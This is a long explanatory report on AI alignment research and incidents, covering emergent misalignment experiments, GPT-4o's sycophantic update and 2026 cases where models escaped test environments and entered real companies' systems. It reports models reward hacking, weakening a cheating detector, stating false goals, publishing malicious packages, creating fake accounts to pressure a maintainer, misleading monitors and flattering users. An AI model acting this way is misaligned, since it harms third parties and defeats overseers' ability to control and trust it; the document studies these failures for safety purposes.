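|---|---|
| Proof that uses only the three rates | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| A million random tests without a leak | Probably below 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Estimate that assumes independence | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| Estimate corrected for the linked neurons | 1 in 1,000,000 |

Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu called the starting point the "presumption of independence" in 2022. The program assumes that two things are unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to go together. This could remove the main obstacle Gross and colleagues faced, which was that their proofs had to allow for the worst possible combination of unexplained deviations in the weights. An estimate can be made by assuming that these deviations mostly cancel out, unless there is evidence in the network that they don't.

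The disadvantage is that an estimate is not a guarantee. In the example, missing one connection made the estimate a thousand times too low. Training might also create connections that are hard to find, and a system that was hiding something might contain them. People would still have to define the behaviour they want to rule out, which is easier for leaking a password than for betraying a user.

The results so far concern small networks. In a paper presented in 2025, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small transformers would produce a particular token, down to about once in a billion. Their methods beat random testing, but the most accurate one searched for inputs that produce the token, and one that worked from the network's internal values did less well. ARC then aimed to match the accuracy of random testing with the same amount of computation, using only the network's structure.

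ARC's researchers have achieved this for some wide networks with random weights, but trained networks are much harder. In January 2026 they published a collection of tiny trained networks, including some that pick out the second-largest number in a list. They could explain versions with 10 and 32 weights well, but not one with 432. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many weights as that one. The approach addresses the right difficulty, since it would replace human understanding with a calculation, but it is far from ready for the systems companies are building now.

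### If capability will not wait

Developers keep producing stronger systems without a theory, so anyone who accepts the argument for theory-first alignment has a reason to slow them down. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt, and *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* summarises their demands. Under a treaty, governments would gather and monitor advanced computing power, outlaw research that advances capability, and if necessary disable data centres that break the rules.

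Großmann quotes a 2026 statement in which MIRI calls for a halt until somebody has solved the alignment problem. He objects that nobody can solve it once and for all, because people's intentions and the world around an AI system keep changing. If he is right, a halt on those terms would never end. MIRI could reply with a less demanding condition, such as requiring developers to have strong reasons to think a system will accept correction as circumstances change. This condition is close to what MIRI wanted from the shutdown button.

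Amodei opposes a halt, but argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies had to advance capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "operational excellence theory of alignment", the view that careful work and moderate caution will be enough. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems of today's systems, but objects that Amodei asserts the rest without arguing for it.

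Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January at the earliest. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that more than 100 technical employees moved from advancing capabilities to projects that included alignment. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that a false public statement of this kind would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward.

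In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving capabilities, and Amodei proposed a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

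| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pre-training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait, applied to every new model | About 2 weeks for AI that fully automates AI research |
| 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every new model | About 2 months for AI that fully automates AI research |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would postpone a later milestone, superintelligence, by 37 days. They used the same project's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They explain that researchers would lose little during a wait because they could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing a car from 90 to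 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

These figures measure how much later dangerous systems would arrive, but Anthropic's stated aim was to prepare better for one model. A hundred people working for six weeks do about twelve person-years of work, which could improve that model's security and training considerably but would not produce the theory that MIRI wants. Amodei has written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and probably an agreement with China.

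The time available for either plan may also be shrinking. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic is improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Amodei has said the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. It will have to judge that progress by audits and tests, because there is no theory yet for determining how much progress is enough.

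## Emergent misalignment and the limits of predicting what training teaches

Defenders of theory-first alignment distrust good behaviour in training because it can be consistent with many goals. In early 2025, researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit led by Owain Evans, discovered by accident that a small amount of bad behaviour in training can also change a model far more than anyone intended.

### Insecure code

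Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, which hackers can exploit, to test whether a model could describe habits it had picked up in training. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports that the model rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, and then its own alignment at 40. The researchers then asked it questions unrelated to code. When one of them wrote that she had had enough of her husband, the model suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment", and *Nature* published their study in 2026.

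The training set contained 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, each followed by an answer with a security flaw. The users had not asked for the flaws, and the answers did not mention them. After this training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia. The researchers compared this model with versions of GPT-4o trained differently.

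| Extra training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | Almost none |
| Insecure code | 20% on eight selected questions, about 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance |
| The same tasks with secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | Almost none |
| Complying with harmful requests | Far fewer than after insecure code |

The controls rule out several simple explanations. Fine-tuning on code was not itself the cause, since secure code did no harm. The flaws alone were not enough either, since the class version used nearly the same code. The effect depended on the assistant giving flawed code to someone who had not asked for it and might not notice the flaws. The last control shows that the model had not merely lost its habit of refusing. It still refused to give a recipe for napalm.

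### What researchers had expected

Before publishing, Evans's team ran a small survey of researchers who did not know the results. The respondents read a long list of plausible experimental results that included the real ones, and rated how surprising each would be. thezvi's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes Evans as saying that the respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

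This was a sensible design because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it, and several commentators did say afterwards that this one was obvious. The survey asked for ratings of surprise rather than probabilities, so it measures forecasting skill only roughly. But Evans said in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted the effect either.

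Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't have called this outcome" and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. He thought it suggested that the model had linked all good things together, so that training it to write bad code also made it bad in other ways. Such a model might stay useful for longer before becoming dangerous, but he did not think this changed how things would end.

### A bad character inside the model

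In June 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They first showed that the effect was not limited to code. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly.

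The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's internal values before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and turned each one up to see what it did. Ten had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was normally active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models suppressed those answers.

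On this account, the model learned to imitate many kinds of character from its pre-training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers makes it more likely to imitate the characters who would give such answers, including the rest of their behaviour. Evans adds that an assistant who is malicious when writing Python but kind and honest otherwise would be a very strange character that hardly appears in the training text.

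In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) calls this type of explanation an "inference" account because it treats the training data as evidence about its author. Suppose, for illustration, that a helpful author puts an unmentioned flaw in 1% of programs and a malicious one does so in 50%. Suppose also that a few malicious authors misbehave only when writing code.

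| Author | Probability at the start | After two flawed programs | After two flawed programs that the user asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | 3% | 98.9% |
| Malicious in general | 1% | 88% | 1% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% |

Both malicious authors fit the code equally well, so the general one remains ten times as likely as the other. When the user asks for the flaws, as in the class control, all three authors would supply them, so the programs are not evidence of malice. The account therefore explains both the main result and the control.

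The calculation does not predict how often a model will misbehave. After 6,000 flawed programs it puts the probability of general malice at about 91%, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 6% or 20% of the questions, depending on the question set. The smaller GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it for code. Evans suspects that weaker models do not understand well enough why the code is bad, but says that nobody has a full explanation. The kind of misconduct depends on the training data. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code were more likely to talk about wanting control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

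The idea of a character has nevertheless helped researchers make at least one new discovery. Evans's team wondered whether harmless data could also produce a bad character. As Qureshi (2026) describes, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that fitted Hitler, such as a favourite composer. None of the facts named him or mentioned politics, and each looked harmless on its own. After the training, the model said its name was Adolf Hitler and gave his political opinions.

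Wang and colleagues also found that the misalignment was easy to undo, at least on their tests. Training the model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to almost zero, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, a level at which the model still passed the tests. But the researchers acknowledged that this was an easy case, because they already knew what behaviour to look for and had questions that brought it out.

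### Cheating on coding tasks

In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. This happens in ordinary training, whereas nobody would deliberately train a commercial model on 6,000 insecure programs. During reinforcement learning on coding tasks, for example, a model can sometimes make the program that checks its answer report success. The researchers took real training tasks that they knew allowed such cheating and gave a Claude model information about the tricks before it started on them.

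As the model learned to cheat, other misconduct also increased. When asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers had it work on code for their own safety research, it tried to weaken a tool for detecting cheating 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but left it misaligned in some longer tasks it carried out on its own.

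The experiment is more realistic than the one with insecure code, although the researchers made cheating easier to learn than it would normally be. OpenAI's results were milder. Wang and colleagues trained a model that cheated on real coding tasks. It gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, so a developer who used only those would have concluded that the model was fine. But it was more deceptive in other tests and more likely to sabotage oversight, and its toxic persona feature was more active.

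Other cases were unplanned. AI companies keep "helpful-only" models, which answer every request, to find out what their systems could do without safeguards. Evans says that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models turned out to have malicious tendencies that the company had not intended. OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-4o recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject.

### Giving permission

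MacDiarmid and colleagues found a counterintuitive remedy, which was to add a line to the training prompts telling the model that it was allowed to cheat. The model cheated as much as before, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. This technique is called inoculation prompting, and Anthropic has used it in training its commercial models.

The explanation is informal. If cheating is forbidden, a model that cheats is learning to be the kind of assistant that breaks rules, but if cheating is permitted, it fits with being a good assistant. Similarly, people who bluff at poker may be honest elsewhere. The same reasoning explains the class control in the original experiment, which had already shown that changing the request could prevent most of the harm. But researchers had no theory that let them calculate how well the remedy would work or where it would fail, so they had to find out by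 testing it.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing bad data with good, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three made models look almost entirely aligned on the usual questions, but the misconduct often returned when a question resembled the training data. One test mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in training, then told the model to write its answers inside a Python template.

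| Model and share of insecure code | Misaligned answers to the usual questions | With the Python template |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Harmless details in a prompt can trigger misaligned behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave good answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. The class control had a similar weakness, because GPT-4.1 trained on that data showed misaligned behavior when a question mentioned educational purposes. With inoculation prompting, even an instruction that meant the opposite of the inoculation prompt could trigger the behavior if its form was similar. The problem was smaller when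 the model trained on its own outputs, as it does in reinforcement learning, but did not disappear.

These results also qualify OpenAI's finding that a little good training is enough to realign a model. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation, and the models still misbehaved when given coding cues. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that realignment looked almost immediate in its experiments too, but largely because the good and bad training answers differed in length.

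Adding clean data can even make misalignment worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, trained a small model on examples of cheating that all carried an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When clean examples with a normal prompt made up four fifths of the data, the rate rose to 16%. They propose that the cheating examples alone leave it unclear whether the misconduct goes with the task or with the prompt, and that the model links it to the prompt once clean examples show similar tasks without misconduct.

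### Rival theories

Other groups have reproduced the effect many times. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes small models that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. It also reports the effect in a model with only half a billion weights. Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, got a similar result by putting bad examples in the prompt, without changing any weights. The exact rates are less certain, and *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that the usual scoring method overestimates the effect, since it can find misalignment even in a model trained on harmless data.

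Researchers still disagree about the cause. Nadaf supports the persona explanation with an experiment on one model with 14 billion weights. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, describing the speaker once as reckless and once as cautious. The difference in the model's internal values was similar across four unrelated subjects, so the model had a general representation of recklessness before any harmful training. Blocking this representation during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model made up to 45.4% of answers misaligned. But blocking it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it may have prevented misalignment partly by preventing learning. The class control also failed in this model, as versions trained on the educational examples gave slightly more misaligned answers than those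 trained on plain insecure code.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reject the persona explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far each test question was from the average training prompt in the original model's internal representations. The closer a question was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The pattern did not appear when they prompted models to play an evil character. Putting the same bad content into code instead of advice roughly halved the misalignment, which fits poorly with the view that the model simply works out what sort of person would write it.

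This is the closest anyone has come to a forecast, because the distances can be calculated before fine-tuning. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that a model's internal values before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores afterwards. However, Li and colleagues' measure ranks questions for a dataset already known to be harmful, and they reported the layer of the network where it worked best. Betley and colleagues could not have used it to predict that fine-tuning on insecure code was dangerous.

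The two explanations may be compatible. A model could learn a bad character and also learn to adopt it mainly in situations like those in training, which would fit the fishing trip. A third proposed explanation is that concepts in a model overlap, so strengthening one also strengthens those it overlaps with. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the evidence for each theory comes from different data, models and training methods, so nobody has been able to test the theories against one another.

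### Would a weaker model have given warning?

Supporters of theory-first alignment can fairly say that a tiny change in training had an effect experts did not foresee, and that the remedies can hide misaligned behavior from the tests meant to detect it. No auditor would naturally think to check whether questions about fishing trigger it. If a much more capable system had such a trigger, its developers might discover it too late.

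The empirical school can point out that the surprise did no harm. Researchers found it in a laboratory, located a feature that controls it within about four months, and had a useful remedy before the end of the year, for which they needed only a partial explanation. Yudkowsky's hopeful interpretation also supports this school, because if the effects of bad training spread, the effects of good training may spread too. Evans expects that they would, but warns that this is not enough. A billion people use ChatGPT each month, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misconduct would affect many of them.

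The empirical approach depends on surprises appearing in models too weak to do much damage, but training on insecure code had little effect on the weaker models that Betley and colleagues tried. A company that experimented only on those models could have missed the problem. Researchers later produced emergent misalignment in very small models, but by then they knew what to look for and had chosen data that brought it out more strongly.

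Evans's survey suggests a way to measure whether prediction is improving. Before a new round of experiments, researchers could use the persona and distance theories to write down predictions of which datasets will cause misconduct, what kind and how often. They could then compare the theories by how accurate those predictions were.

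## Flattery in GPT-4o and the 2026 break-ins during security tests

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and in 2026 Anthropic found that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Both failures came from ordinary development of commercial models, whereas in most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers chose the bad training data on purpose. Both companies published detailed accounts of what their tests had missed.

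### An update that pleased its users

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

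By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong with the model. It changed its standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving the model's memory of its users and newer data. According to OpenAI, each change looked good by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

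Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 4 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores by 1.5 points in favour of the flattering reply. With one change, the honest reply still leads by 2.5 points, and with two it leads by 1. With all three, the flattering reply leads by half a point, so training makes flattery more likely.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives results from retraining the model without one of the changes, which would have tested the explanation directly.

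OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model generally scored well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none specifically reported flattery. No test required for a launch measured flattery, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk and its published rules for model behaviour discouraged flattery. OpenAI launched the update because users liked it, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

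The users' approval was weak evidence because their trial counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things, and the new training had rewarded the model for getting them. A flattering model could therefore do better in the trial than an honest one. Researchers already had reason to expect this, since Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had found in 2023 that people sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

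After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding tests for flattery to its launch process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block a launch over problems such as deception or a bad personality even when the measurements looked good.

### Break-ins during security tests

AI companies test their models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a secret hidden on another machine. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that within a day the company found three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of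 real organisations. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In September, Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and a much wider search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. In all four cases, the instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the test setup had left the connection open.

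| Model | How its written reasoning mostly described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of tokens, after eight failed attempts to give up |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company taking part in the exercise | It lost access to the company's system |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Its time ran out |
| An internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a real company | It stopped by itself |

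Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. The repository removed the package within an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's database.

Meta confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's "An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing" (August 2026), and Google confirmed others, according to The Indian Express's "Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI" (September 2026).

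### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Its instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation, so it thought they had arguably been reasonable to treat real companies as part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They had interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also regretted relying on what the models wrote as evidence of what they believed.

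At one point Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. Researchers later showed the responses it had received from the systems, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said this after only 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence but rarely did so in the middle of a task.

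The researchers also edited the transcripts and ran the models again from the edited points.

| Model | What the researchers added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger hints that the internet was real | It mentioned this possibility much more often, but carried on about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that it had reached the public internet | It never continued by the same route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs |
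| Mythos 5 | A reminder to stay within the exercise | It stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder had just appeared, and in 40% if it had appeared three turns earlier |
| Opus 4.7 | Evidence that the company was real | Little change |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice forbidding access | It acted against the company in 23% of runs instead of 69% |

The results for Opus 4.7 suggest that it would have stopped if it had known it lacked permission, but it did not check. Anthropic also revised its view of the internal research model. In July, it had been encouraged that this model, its most recent, stopped after recognising a real company. But when researchers reran the model from the same point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original result may have been luck.

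The evidence so far comes from what the models wrote and did. Anthropic also examined the numerical values inside the models with two tools. One translates these values into a paragraph of plain language, and the other measures how closely they resemble the values that usually precede a given word. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these, the first tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the model had not written this. The model may have had doubts it did not express, but the tool can make things up, and Anthropic considers results from model internals inconclusive by themselves. The case for calling the conduct misaligned therefore rests mainly on the transcripts and the repeated runs.

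Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they had done.

### Looking for a cause

Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of misconduct this serious. Anthropic had never run a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. METR (2026) also tested Mythos 5 before release, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but these measured the model's capabilities and would not have shown whether it would respect limits.

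Anthropic had one faint warning beforehand. It trained two versions of Mythos 5 and gave only one of them practice on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, rewarding it only for accepting failure. The version without this practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. OpenAI had also chosen the model people preferred despite a weak sign of trouble a year earlier. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out the practice was a mistake.

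A later experiment supports this judgement. Anthropic scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10 (worst). Partway through training, Mythos 5 averaged about 5.2. With a wider range of alignment training from that point, the average fell to 2.8. The version Anthropic chose ended at 4.1.

This suggests how to reduce biased reasoning but does not explain where it came from, and Anthropic found no definite root cause. It suspects that flawed training tasks, which models can pass only, or more easily, by cheating, contributed to the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 such tasks. In a simplified simulation, that model attacked an imitation of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of the commercial models Anthropic tested did. But biased reasoning did not become more common during Mythos 5's training, so the training tasks do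 not seem to have rewarded it directly.

Anthropic also suggests that models may assume they are in a simulation because many of their training tasks are simulations. The assumption would usually be right in training, just as grass in a photograph is usually a good sign of a cow.

Anthropic now has a program that stops a test when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The company asks outside testers to check that each exercise is sealed off and solvable, and to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as descriptions of the test. It has also added similar situations to its pre-release tests and expanded its alignment training.

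### What would have prevented the failures

OpenAI could have prevented the flattery by testing for it or by delaying the launch when expert testers were uneasy. Neither step required knowing how GPT-4o represents praise. A theory of generalisation might have predicted how the changes would combine, but measuring the result would have been easier.

A sealed network, an ordinary engineering precaution, would have prevented all four of Anthropic's break-ins. It would have kept the models from reaching real targets, but it would not have made them more careful. An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows the difference, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI's count of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's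 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs.

In the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted, and concludes that test environments must prevent harm no matter how the models behave. This rule is right for tests but harder to apply to the agents that companies sell, because many of them need internet access to work.

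Better tests might have revealed the misconduct early enough to correct it. A mechanistic explanation could have helped monitors notice doubts missing from the model's written reasoning, but a simpler change, hiding that reasoning from the monitors, would also have helped. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%.

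A theory of generalisation would have been most useful when Anthropic had to choose between the two versions of Mythos 5. The company was not confident it could predict the effects of the extra training, and had some weak evidence that the training made the model lazy. With a good theory, it could have calculated how much harm leaving that training out would do, instead of having to learn this by experiment after the incidents.

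### Whether conduct is improving

Anthropic has since tested its models in simulations based on the incidents. In one, the only solution to a capture-the-flag exercise lies outside the permitted area. In another, the models do ordinary software work that they can finish only by trying to get past the limits of the test environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment |
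|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The newest models do much better than Mythos 5 on both tests. They also try to leave the test environment far less often than the older models, but they are more likely than Opus 4.6 to do something severely harmful in the security exercise. Misconduct rates in that exercise are probably higher than in normal use, because another AI system was trying to provoke it.

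Biased reasoning has also declined. Most older models averaged between 4.5 and 5.9 on Anthropic's scale, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 average about 1.7 and 1.6. This is fairly good evidence of a real improvement, because Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely when it trained the two newer models, and so was not training them to do well on that measure. The system card for Mythos 5.1 still records some biased reasoning.

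The improvement is hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they recognise tests.

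AISI's own experiments suggest that a model's belief that it is in a simulation is a poor excuse for misconduct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence of misalignment even if the model has written that nothing is real. This is sensible, since the break-ins showed that models can be badly wrong about what is real.

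Outside evaluators have had limited access to the evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assessed Anthropic's claims using only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that METR's researchers have since received much wider access, which should make later reviews more informative.

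### Doubts about unreleased models

People inside the companies have seen stronger models than the ones in these published results. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources said these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading cover stories for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

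OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow down releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

The sources gave Mills no failure rates to compare with those of released models, and outsiders cannot check their accounts. But their doubts point to a weakness in the published record, which will mostly cover better-behaved models if companies hold back the ones they cannot control. Released models could then look safer each year while the strongest models became harder to control.

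Even a complete record would be a poor basis for forecasting how the next model will behave. Mythos 5 scored worse on biased reasoning than its predecessor, Mythos Preview, averaging about 4 compared with 2.4. It also took severely harmful actions about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier decline in biased reasoning would have expected a better score from Mythos 5. Nobody has found a scaling law for behavior like the ones for loss.

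A stronger model may also make the tests less reliable. Anthropic warns that future models may recognise tests and behave better during them, or evade its monitors. Eventually their actions may become too sophisticated for a test to simulate. Mythos 5's reasoning misled a monitor even though Anthropic found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest. A more capable model that intended to mislead a monitor would probably be harder to catch.

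Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots" and used them to improve its tests, monitors and training. The empirical school expects more such warnings before a failure becomes catastrophic, while MIRI expects too few. The record of Claude's conduct cannot settle this dispute because no model in it is known to have had a realistic chance of seizing control.
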